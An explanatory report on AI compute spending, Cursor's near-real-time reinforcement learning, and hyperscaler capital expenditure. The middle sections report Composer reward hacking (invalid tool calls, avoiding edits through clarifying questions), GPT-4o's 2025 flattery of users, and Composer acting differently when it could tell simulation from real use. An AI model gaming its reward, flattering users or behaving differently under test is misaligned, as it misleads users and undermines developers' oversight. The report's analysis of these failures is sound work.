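Epoch AI reports the same pattern at other AI laboratories, and the estimates that Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu made from public filings in 2026 also suggest it. The evidence covers few companies, though. Epoch had enough data to divide spending into R&D compute, other compute, staff and other costs for only three companies, Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and it couldn't separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

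By Epoch's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its $16.3 billion of compute spending in 2025 roughly evenly between R&D and serving, or about $8 billion each. Spending on serving therefore grew nearly fivefold in a year, while spending on R&D compute grew by about 60%, so R&D's share of the total fell.

### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Most of these figures come from press reports. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a more direct account in the prospectus it filed publicly on 26 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. A prospectus is the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public.

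Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The prospectus doesn't divide the total neatly by purpose, but it reports that the cost of revenue, mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion, up from $1.02 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates how much of the rest went to free users and treats what remains as training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. By that estimate, the remainder was at least $5.93 billion, up from at least $1.20 billion.

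The table puts the two companies side by side. Serving includes free users for both.

| Developer and period | Compute bill | Serving | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about 25% | about 75% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about 50% | about 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | at most 49% | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at most 34% | at least 66% |

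The shares moved in opposite directions, which is more surprising because Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the two half-years while the cost of serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and says its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it could supply. Tom's Hardware points out that serving costs may therefore have stayed low partly because Anthropic ran short of chips. Even so, at least two thirds of the compute bill went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared across all its work and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

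Some of the difference between the two companies comes from accounting. Anthropic pays for the chips that run Claude on its cloud partners' platforms, and Epoch estimates that these made up roughly 10% of its compute in 2025. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips Microsoft used to run the OpenAI models it sold, so OpenAI's spending doesn't include them. Epoch thinks they may have equaled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. At that upper limit, including them would raise the serving share for OpenAI's models in 2025 from half to about 60%.

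Internal use also makes it harder to separate research compute from the compute used to serve customers. When an Anthropic engineer has Claude write code for an experiment, the chips do the same work as they do for a customer, but the cost falls under research. As more researchers work through AI agents, a growing part of "research compute" may go to running models for their own developers.

The prospectus can also be used to check the press reports. Journalists had put Anthropic's 2025 cloud compute spending at $6.8 billion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) gives the company's own figure for compute and infrastructure, which Reuters took from an earlier draft, as $7.33 billion. That is 8% higher, well within the 20% error Epoch had allowed for. The two categories may not match exactly, but the reported totals look accurate enough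 to use. The breakdown of those totals is less certain.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Neither the prospectus nor the estimates from it separate experiments from final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who treat experimental compute as a separate input to progress, name the division of R&D spending as one of the biggest unknowns in their field. They ask laboratories to publish how much they spend on people, data, experiments and the use of AI models in research. Until laboratories publish those figures, the claim that most R&D compute goes to experiments is a reasonable estimate only for a few companies in a few years.

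### Why parallel experiments shorten the wait

A developer with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments at once. Each run takes as long as before, but the developer can still answer a research question much sooner.

The simplest gain from extra chips is a shorter queue, because more experiments can run at once, though each takes as long as before. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas to test and each needs 1,000 chips for a week. With 1,000 chips, the last result arrives after almost two years. With 10,000 it arrives after ten weeks, and with 100,000 after one.

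Parallel runs help most when good ideas are rare. If one idea in 20 improves the model, a team that tests them one at a time needs 20 runs on average to find one. If it tests 20 at once, it has a 64% chance of at least one success in the first round, and if it tests 60 at once, the chance is 95%.

Spare chips also make results more reliable, because chance affects the score of every run. A team that runs each version four times and averages the scores halves the random error. Without spare chips, the four runs would take four times as long as one.

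Even tests that depend on earlier results can partly overlap. Say a researcher has three yes-or-no decisions to make, each requires a week-long test, and each result determines the next test. In sequence, the tests take three weeks. With enough chips, the researcher can start the first test, both possible second tests and all four possible third tests on the same day, and have all seven results after a week. Four of the runs turn out to be unnecessary, but the researcher has saved two weeks.

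The number of runs needed rises quickly as the chain gets longer. Ten decisions would take 1,023 runs, so no laboratory can do this for long. Developers want faster chips as well as more of them because a faster chip shortens every step in the chain without wasting any runs.

Epoch estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. It also estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One such run would once have taken up most of a developer's chips.

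How much extra computing power speeds up research depends on whether the laboratory is short of chips or short of good ideas. Public records don't show how long researchers waited for results, so outsiders can't compare a laboratory's experimental cycle in 2025 with its cycle in 2020. The spending shows only that developers thought the experiments were worth the money.

### GPT-5 and the move to post-training

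OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. A new generation had normally used far more training compute than the last, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5 came from a very large pre-training run. Until 2024, developers usually improved language models through larger pre-training runs, and post-training took only a small part of the compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. It did much better at mathematics and programming. Developers could then also use extra compute for reinforcement learning, and because they had spent so little on it before, they could increase it several times over at modest cost.

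Epoch argues that OpenAI got more improvement for its money, and sooner, by putting more post-training into a smaller model. The same post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more chips and time, while competitors were releasing new models every few months. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, both during reinforcement learning and when serving users. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens and GPT-5 at $1.25. Prices don't measure size directly, but the 60-fold difference fits Epoch's explanation.

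Post-training also gives faster feedback than pre-training. A pre-training run starts from random weights, and a team may wait months for a model worth testing on hard tasks. Post-training starts from a checkpoint that already works, so the team can try several recipes on copies of it and drop the weak ones within hours or days. Computing takes up a larger share of this cycle than of a whole model generation, so faster chips shorten it by a larger proportion.

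Post-training can't fully replace pre-training, because it works on what the model has already learned. Each tenfold increase in post-training compute also costs ten times as much as the last, so the cheap gains run out. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

The evidence comes from only two models, both from OpenAI, which has not published the training compute of either. The comparison also covers only the training of the released models. If OpenAI ran hundreds of experiments to find GPT-5's post-training recipe, GPT-5 could have used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still have cost more to develop.

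A list of the largest training runs is also a poor guide to this shift. Grok 4, the largest known run, came out a month before GPT-5, so the record was still rising while a leading developer was reducing its training compute.

Frequent releases are consistent with shorter cycles. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 in 2026, the last in September. Outsiders can't tell from the version numbers which of these came from a new pre-training run and which from further post-training of an existing model.

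## Products that retrain on their users' behavior within hours

A few products change far more often than their companies announce new versions, because developers retrain the model on what users did with it earlier the same day. These are the clearest cases of near-real-time feedback that includes people's reactions as well as test scores.

### Recommendation systems learned from clicks first

A recommendation system predicts which video, product or ad a person will respond to. People's interests can shift within minutes, so a model that learned only from last week's clicks is out of date. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, dealt with this problem.

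Monolith writes users' clicks, likes and purchases to one queue and the details of what they saw to another. A program matches the two and turns each pair into a training example. The training servers train the model on these examples as they arrive, and every few minutes they send new weights to the servers that choose what users see.

The models take up several terabytes, too much to copy every few minutes. Most of that space holds embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent one user or item, and only a small share of them change in any minute. Monolith sends only the embeddings that changed, which comes to about 400 megabytes for 100,000 of them. It updates the rest of the network once a day, when traffic is lowest.

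To test how much the update interval matters, the team took seven days of ad clicks from a public dataset, trained a model on the first five and simulated live updates over the last two. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one. The model scored about 79.4% without updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with updates every 30 minutes. Hourly updates therefore gave most of the benefit.

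ByteDance also ran a live test on one of its ad models, in which online training raised AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. The gain in the simulation was less than half a percent, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The comparison model in the live test may have gone much longer without retraining.

The retraining cycle is short because clicks arrive quickly and engineers found a way to send small updates. Faster arithmetic probably played a small part. A user may buy something days after first seeing it, however, so Monolith keeps the details on disk until the purchase happens.

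### Tab, a language model that learns from the Tab key

Written answers are usually harder to score than clicks, but code completion is an exception. Cursor, an AI code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts what a programmer will do next and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day.

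In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

**0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25**

The model therefore scores best if it shows a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on whether it leads to further edits.

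Training then uses a policy gradient. The policy is the model, viewed as a rule for choosing actions, and the method rests on this relationship:

**gradient of expected reward = average of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken)**

For each suggestion, the computer calculates which changes to the weights would make that suggestion more likely and multiplies them by the reward. This adjusts the weights to make accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely.

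The formula holds only if the actions in the average come from the current version of the model. Engineers call such data on-policy. After a single update, the logged suggestions come from a slightly older version. Suppose a model shows too many doubtful suggestions and users reject most of them. One update makes it show fewer. If the next update uses the same log, those rejections push it to show even fewer, although it has already stopped making many of the suggestions that users rejected. After several rounds it would hold back good suggestions too.

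Cursor therefore has to deploy each new checkpoint to users before it can take the next training step. In September 2025, deploying a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next one took 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with a fifth fewer interruptions.

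### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's larger model, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains it on real use:

1. Cursor deploys a checkpoint behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user.
2. The editor records what users do with the model's work, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
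3. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
4. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
5. Cursor runs the new version through automated tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
6. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes live and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day, each trained on fully or almost fully on-policy data.

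Composer's rewards are much noisier than Tab's. Simulated training can compare 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, which helps distinguish good work from an easy task. A real user makes a request only once, and if they are unhappy, the model may have done badly, the task may have been nearly impossible, or the user may have changed their mind. Isolating the model's contribution requires averaging over very many sessions. Similar noise determines the critical batch size in pre-training, but user reactions are far noisier. Jackson and colleagues say that even on-policy training needs large batches before it makes progress.

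### What Cursor measured

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which show different versions to different users at the same time. Jackson and colleagues report these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (the wait for a response) | −10.3% |

Cursor ran the tests and published the results itself, without sample sizes or confidence intervals, and didn't specify whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. If they are relative, and 10% of responses drew a dissatisfied follow-up before, the rate fell to about 9.7%. It would take roughly 75,000 responses per version to tell a drop of that size from chance. Cursor very likely had that many, so the gains are probably real but small.

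The three results may also not be independent. People are often happier with a faster tool, so some of the drop in complaints could come from the shorter wait rather than better code.

### What later versions changed

Most of the gains that Cursor announced for later versions came from simulated tasks. For Composer 2, the company trained an open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, further on code and then ran large-scale RL in simulated coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the May 2026 version started from the same base and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The announcement doesn't list learning from live users among the reasons for the improvement.

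Composer 2.5 used a new kind of feedback. A long session can contain hundreds of tool calls, so a single bad one barely changes the final score. Cursor's engineers inserted a short hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools. They recorded the model's probabilities for the next words with the hint in place, then trained the model to produce those probabilities without it. This applies the correction to the step that went wrong.

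In April 2026 Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the two began training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute. Constantin (2026) reported on 8 July, in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*, that a launch was imminent. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) called the newly released Grok 4.6 an early look at what the two could build together. The editor became Grok Build on 30 November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Neither the Composer 2.5 announcement nor the August one gives a new figure for the five-hour cycle.

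### Chips that write and chips that learn

RL splits the chips' work between two parts of the system, which SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calls the generator and the trainer. The generator writes rollouts, and the trainer adjusts the weights.

Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview, describes how Cursor divided this work. Federico Cassano led the research on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov works at Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure. A simulated session can run to about 50 turns and take five to ten minutes or longer. If the trainer and the machines generating sessions took turns, about half the capacity would sit idle, so Cursor and Fireworks run both continuously. This makes some of the data stale, since the weights may have changed by the time a session ends, but Dzhulgakov says the extra computing more than makes up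 for it.

In theory, one chip generating tokens can supply three chips training on them, because generating a token takes one pass through the network and learning from it takes about three. In practice, developers have often given two thirds of a cluster to generation, which Cassano blames on poorly optimized open-source software.

Long sessions can hold up short ones, so Cursor spreads the work across processes to waste less capacity, according to a talk summary from the conference organizer AI Engineer.

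Chips that train a model have to work in lockstep over fast links, and large clusters with such links are hard to find. Chips that generate the model's outputs don't need them. For Composer 2, Cursor trained on one cluster and generated on others, using four clusters in different parts of the world. During quiet hours, it also borrowed GPUs that served Composer 1.5 to customers. Every 5 to 15 minutes the trainer produced a new set of weights, about a terabyte in size. Sending only the changes made the transfer about 20 times smaller, and it usually took less than a minute.

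In the live loop, users' own sessions replace the simulated ones. The serving chips do the generation, which Cursor would have to pay for anyway. But the training GPUs are idle for long stretches, because they need strictly on-policy data and have to wait for people to react to the latest version of the model. Cassano calls live RL "pretty inefficient" for this reason.

### Where faster chips stop helping

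Composer's users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit. If that hour is part of the five-hour cycle, no chip can bring the cycle below one hour, and moving data and deploying the new version also take time. Cursor hasn't published a breakdown of the five hours.

Longer tasks lengthen the wait for users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours. If users take four hours to react instead of one, and nothing else changes, a five-hour cycle becomes an eight-hour one. Cassano also expects the cycle to lengthen again as tasks get longer, although the team was trying to shorten it at the time. But a user who judges a finished piece of work gives a clearer signal than one who judges a single edit.

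Traffic also limits how quickly a product can retrain. Tab gets about 33 million requests in two hours. A product with 400,000 requests a day would need 83 days to collect that many. For a smaller company, a shortage of users may therefore matter more than a shortage of chips.

A model can't learn its basic skills from a live product. People won't use a bad model, so they give it no feedback, and its failures annoy the customers who do try it. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation, where a strange attempt uses up only some GPU time, and then refines the model with live training once it is good enough to release.

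### What the reward left out

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In live training, a flaw anywhere in the chain from the editor to the reward can cause it, and Cursor has published two cases.

Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file. At first, Cursor discarded any session with an invalid tool call from the training data. Training therefore didn't penalize failures that began with an invalid call, and Composer started to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

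In the other case, Composer could avoid the risk of a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making an edit, because part of its reward came from the edits it made. If a good edit earns one point and a bad one loses one, an edit with a 40% chance of being good has an expected score of −0.2, while a question scores zero. Composer asked more and more questions and made fewer edits until Cursor's monitoring picked up the trend and the team changed the reward. Tab also scores zero for doing nothing, but there the zero is deliberate because a doubtful suggestion is better left unshown.

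Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are more likely in live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users complain, and each complaint works like a bug report. The argument is convincing for broken tool calls, which annoy people right away, but not for hacks whose results users like.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably made things worse because people sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early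 assessment, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

The model did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because of the users' approval.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about another day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

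OpenAI had made only five major updates of this kind since May 2024, and each went through a review. A product that retrains every five hours could have released nine more checkpoints between that Friday and Sunday, each trained on reactions to the one before. If users reward flattery, each round would make the model more flattering.

### When models improve from feedback and when they decay

Research suggests that the outcome of retraining on user feedback depends mostly on whether the feedback reflects what happened. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, gave small language models 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated store. A simulated user reacted to each attempt, and every night the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The study covered 127 runs, some a year long.

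The models began with a score of about 13 out of 100. When the true outcome was used to judge their work, they reached 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work reached 55 in a week and fell back to 27 by day 14. Kongsilp then added a separate model that read the users' reactions. An early version counted polite thanks as success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training. A stricter version waited for a clear verdict. It kept four of five runs close to the best result for two weeks, but by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were wrong. Kongsilp doesn't know why, but the models had only about two usable lessons a day, which may be too few to maintain a skill.

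In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had really changed their booking and thanked it either way, so 80% of the lessons came from failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training only on real successes also lowered the overall success rate, from 23% to 13%, perhaps because about three quarters of those lessons came from one type of task.

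These were very small models with simulated users, and in the store the models mostly learned to complete a purchase. The warning about polite users probably applies to larger products too. Composer is less exposed to this problem than a general chatbot, because programmers can run the code and don't keep edits out of politeness. But a programmer can keep code with a security flaw for months without noticing.

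*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, a Microsoft Research study by Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), had better results. Models played two text-based puzzle games without knowing the rules. After each round, the model wrote down lessons from its games and was then trained to play as if it had those lessons in front of it. Scores rose from round to round, and by the third round one model's answers were about 30% shorter. Training on the model's own outputs also caused less forgetting of other skills than training on another model's outputs. The models always received accurate feedback on whether a move had failed, which users often don't provide.

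A product can apply even honest feedback too widely. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out that one message may correct a fact, ask for an analogy from cooking and request an unrelated poem. Only the correction should change how the model answers everybody. Their method sends corrections to one add-on to the model and optional preferences to another, which decides case by case whether a preference applies. The method discards the rest of the feedback. They report strong results on two benchmarks of learning from feedback. A product that turns each session into a single reward can't make these distinctions, so the habits of its most active users may become the default for everyone.

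### What testing fits into five hours

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update lists the checks the company runs before a release. The last column is an estimate of how each check would fare in a cycle like Cursor's.

| Check | What it needs | Fits into five hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of coding, math and chat | Chips | Yes, if enough chips are free |
| Automated safety tests, such as answers about suicide | Chips and reliable scoring | Mostly |
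| Hands-on testing by experts | People's time and judgment | A brief check only |
| Attempts by specialists to provoke harmful behavior | Skilled people, often for days | No |
| A/B test with a small group | Users' reactions | Only for quick reactions |

More accelerators speed up automated tests, which can run in parallel, but those tests only catch problems that somebody has thought to test for. OpenAI's automated test results looked good in April 2025, and the hint of trouble came from human testers. Adding an hour of hands-on testing per checkpoint would lengthen Cursor's cycle by a fifth.

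Small regressions can also add up. Five-hour cycles allow 33 releases a week. If a developer compares each checkpoint only with the previous one and accepts losses of up to 0.5% as noise, quality could fall by 15% in a week without any test failing. Also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version would catch this, and it takes little extra computing.

A clean result in simulated tests before release may also fail to predict what users will see. Cassano says that Composer sometimes behaved differently when it could tell a simulated environment from a real one. Cursor relies partly on monitoring after release, which is how it found the drop in edits.

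A developer could run automated tests on every checkpoint, keep expert testing for a weekly or monthly review, and limit how far the model may drift between reviews. That may be enough for a code editor, since users notice most bad edits within an hour and the developer can replace a faulty checkpoint the same day. This approach would be much riskier for a chatbot that people ask for personal advice. OpenAI concluded from its own case that no launch is small, and it now says it will block a release over problems such as deception or personality even when the A/B results look good.

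## What company accounts show about spending on chips and data centers

Trial runs, large training runs and live retraining all need chips bought in advance. Much of the money comes from four hyperscalers: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. Every quarter they report their capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on assets that last for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment.

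### Spending since 2023

The table gives each company's capex by calendar year, in billions of dollars. The figures up to 2025 come from the companies' own results. The last column gives the companies' guidance as of late October 2026, from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), an independent tally.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 48.1 | 77.7 | 128.3 | about 220 |
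| Alphabet | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.4 | 195 to 205 |
| Microsoft | 41.2 | 75.6 | 118.0 | about 170 |
| Meta | 28.1 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 135 to 145 |
| Total | about 150 | about 245 | about 410 | 720 to 740 |

Spending rose 64% in 2024 and 67% in 2025. If it matches the midpoint of the companies' guidance, it will rise another 78% in 2026, to almost five times its 2023 level.

The companies measure this spending differently. Alphabet counts cash purchases. Amazon subtracts the money it gets from selling equipment and from incentives. Microsoft adds the value of new finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases because the company uses the asset for most of its useful life. Meta adds only the principal it repays on such leases.

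Nvidia's data-center revenue has grown even faster, from $15.0 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $47.5 billion, $115.2 billion and $193.7 billion in the next three years. Nvidia also sells to many companies besides these four, so its revenue can't be read as a share of their capex. But a 13-fold increase in three years means that much more of the world's data-center spending now goes to accelerators.

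### One quarter, several totals

Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts the four companies' capex in the third quarter of 2026 at $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald's total is just over $210 billion, and nearly all of the difference between the two estimates comes from Amazon.

Amazon (2026) reports cash flow for the past twelve months, so its spending on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 has to be calculated. In the year to September, Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion, and it had a shortfall of $42.4 billion after buying property and equipment, so it spent $210.7 billion. The same calculation using Amazon's previous release gives $169.0 billion for the year to June. The difference of $41.7 billion is the increase over the third quarter of 2025, when Amazon spent $34.2 billion according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025).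 Spending in the third quarter of 2026 was therefore $75.9 billion. CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) gives $77.3 billion, probably before deductions, and Fitzgerald's figure of $78.7 billion includes finance leases.

Microsoft's capex figure depends even more on the definition. Its capex including finance leases was $45.2 billion, up 30%. Its cash payments for property and equipment were $39.4 billion, up 103%, according to Freedom Bunker's market commentary *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). The Chinese news agency 财联社 reports in *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) that Microsoft attributes the gap to the delay between receiving equipment and paying for it, and to a smaller share of leases.

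With Microsoft's cash figure in place of the larger one, the four companies spent about $202 billion, more than double the year before. The usual total rose about 83%. Both calculations are correct, but mixing the two in one comparison would give a badly wrong result.

### What the money buys

Microsoft spends about three quarters of its capex on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and ordinary processors. A year earlier the share was half. Its quarterly spending on these assets nearly doubled over the year, from roughly $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on everything else, mostly buildings and long leases, fell from $17 billion to $11 billion. Total capex rose by less than a third.

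In the third quarter, Alphabet put about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment and the rest into data centers. S&P Global (2026) gave a split of 60 to 40 in July but counted networking with data centers, so the difference between the two splits doesn't show a trend.

Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). By Fitzgerald's figures, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, accounted for about 65% of its capex in the quarter, leaving more than $27 billion for the rest of the company.

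None of the four companies reports how much of its capital spending is for AI, or separates training from serving. A server can train a model one month and answer users the next, so a company may not know the split when it orders the machine. Laboratories' records are a better guide to the split.

Capex also leaves out some of the computing power a company uses, because rent for cloud capacity is mostly an operating expense. In July, Alphabet said it was short of supply and was renting capacity from other cloud companies, which costs more than using its own. Meta owns 20% of two data center projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that are together expected to cost $41 billion. Meta's share is about $8 billion, and other investors pay the rest. Meta starts paying rent on the two sites in 2028 and 2029.

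*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at the end of September, Alphabet had $1.08 trillion in spending commitments stretching past 2031. Of this, $924 billion was for future purchases and $152 billion was for leases that hadn't started and other obligations. The total exceeded the $1.003 trillion book value of Alphabet's assets.

### What a training run costs

The cost of a run follows from the formula for its length:

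**cost = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved) × price of chip time**

Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a round figure for illustration, and runs at 35% of its peak speed. Training GPT-3 would then take about 250,000 chip-hours and cost about $500,000. The same run on V100s takes two million chip-hours, so a V100 would have to rent for 25 cents an hour to match that cost.

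Training Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take 400 million H100-hours and cost about $800 million on the same assumptions. Computing has become cheaper, but far too slowly to offset the growth in training runs. Epoch AI estimates that each year performance per dollar improves by about 30%, while the compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Ben Cottier and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of the largest training runs from the wear on the hardware and the electricity. It found that this cost had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016, and put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about $40 million. On that trend, the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. With the cost of the staff who developed each model included, hardware made up 47% to 67% of the total, staff 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%.

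Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to acquire, 20 times the cost of the training run. The run's cost includes only part of the purchase price because OpenAI could go on using the hardware afterward. The high purchase price is part of the reason few developers train models of this size. A company that can't rent has to pay all of it, even if it needs the cluster for only three months.

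According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025), the leading cluster in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, hardware worth about $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts. The hardware cost of the leading cluster had grown by a factor of about 1.9 a year, and its performance by a factor of 2.5. Performance per dollar therefore improved by about 30% a year, the same rate that Epoch found for single chips. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated that a one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. This is a seller's estimate, but it explains how a company can plan to spend $200 billion in a year.

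### How the companies pay

For most of their history these companies paid for their buildings and servers out of what their businesses earned. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment.

| Company | Period | Cash from operations | Property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 months to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |
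| Alphabet | third quarter of 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2026 | $58.0 billion | $39.4 billion | $18.6 billion |

Amazon's figure looks much worse than the others partly because it covers a year. It has also fallen quickly, from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, then to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026 and −$7.6 billion in the year to June. Fitzgerald puts the total for all four companies over the past twelve months at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

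Alphabet's shortfall had causes besides capex. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) shows that working capital, such as stock and unpaid bills, took up $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. Alphabet now sells complete TPU systems to other companies, and its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. It also paid a European Commission fine.

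In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet raised about $147 billion, although its capex exceeded its operating cash by only about $5 billion. In the first half of the year it took in $56.2 billion from new debt, $30.5 billion from common shares and $19.1 billion from preferred shares that later convert into common ones, according to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator. In the third quarter it added $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares.

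In the first half Alphabet also spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions and intangible assets and $22.1 billion on securities that don't trade on a market, mostly stakes in private companies. Its cash and marketable securities nearly doubled, from $126.8 billion to $242.5 billion. It stopped buying back its own shares, after spending $28.3 billion on them in the first half of 2025. Alphabet seems to be raising money ahead of larger bills. One of its bonds falls due in 2126, while its servers have a useful life of about six years.

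Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares with its results. Sözcü's *Meta’nın kârı beklentinin yüzde 50 altında kaldı* (2026) reports that the shares are meant to help finance Meta's AI plans and would let its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sell stock without losing control. Giving shareholders one new share for each share they own raises no money, but Meta can then sell more of the new class. Business Standard reports that Meta is considering raising $95 billion in equity.

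Companies raise a large part of their outside funding by selling bonds. The Italian news site LaC News24 (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. But Microsoft repaid $4.85 billion of debt last quarter, according to *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %* in the French trade publication ChannelNews.

Chipmakers also finance some of their customers. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI deployed Nvidia systems. The next month AMD agreed to let OpenAI acquire up to 160 million AMD shares at a nominal price if it met targets for buying AMD's chips. Such deals help developers with little cash order more hardware. They also make the chipmaker's sales weaker evidence of demand, because the customer is partly spending the chipmaker's own money.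 If the customer fails, the chipmaker loses the sales and the investment.

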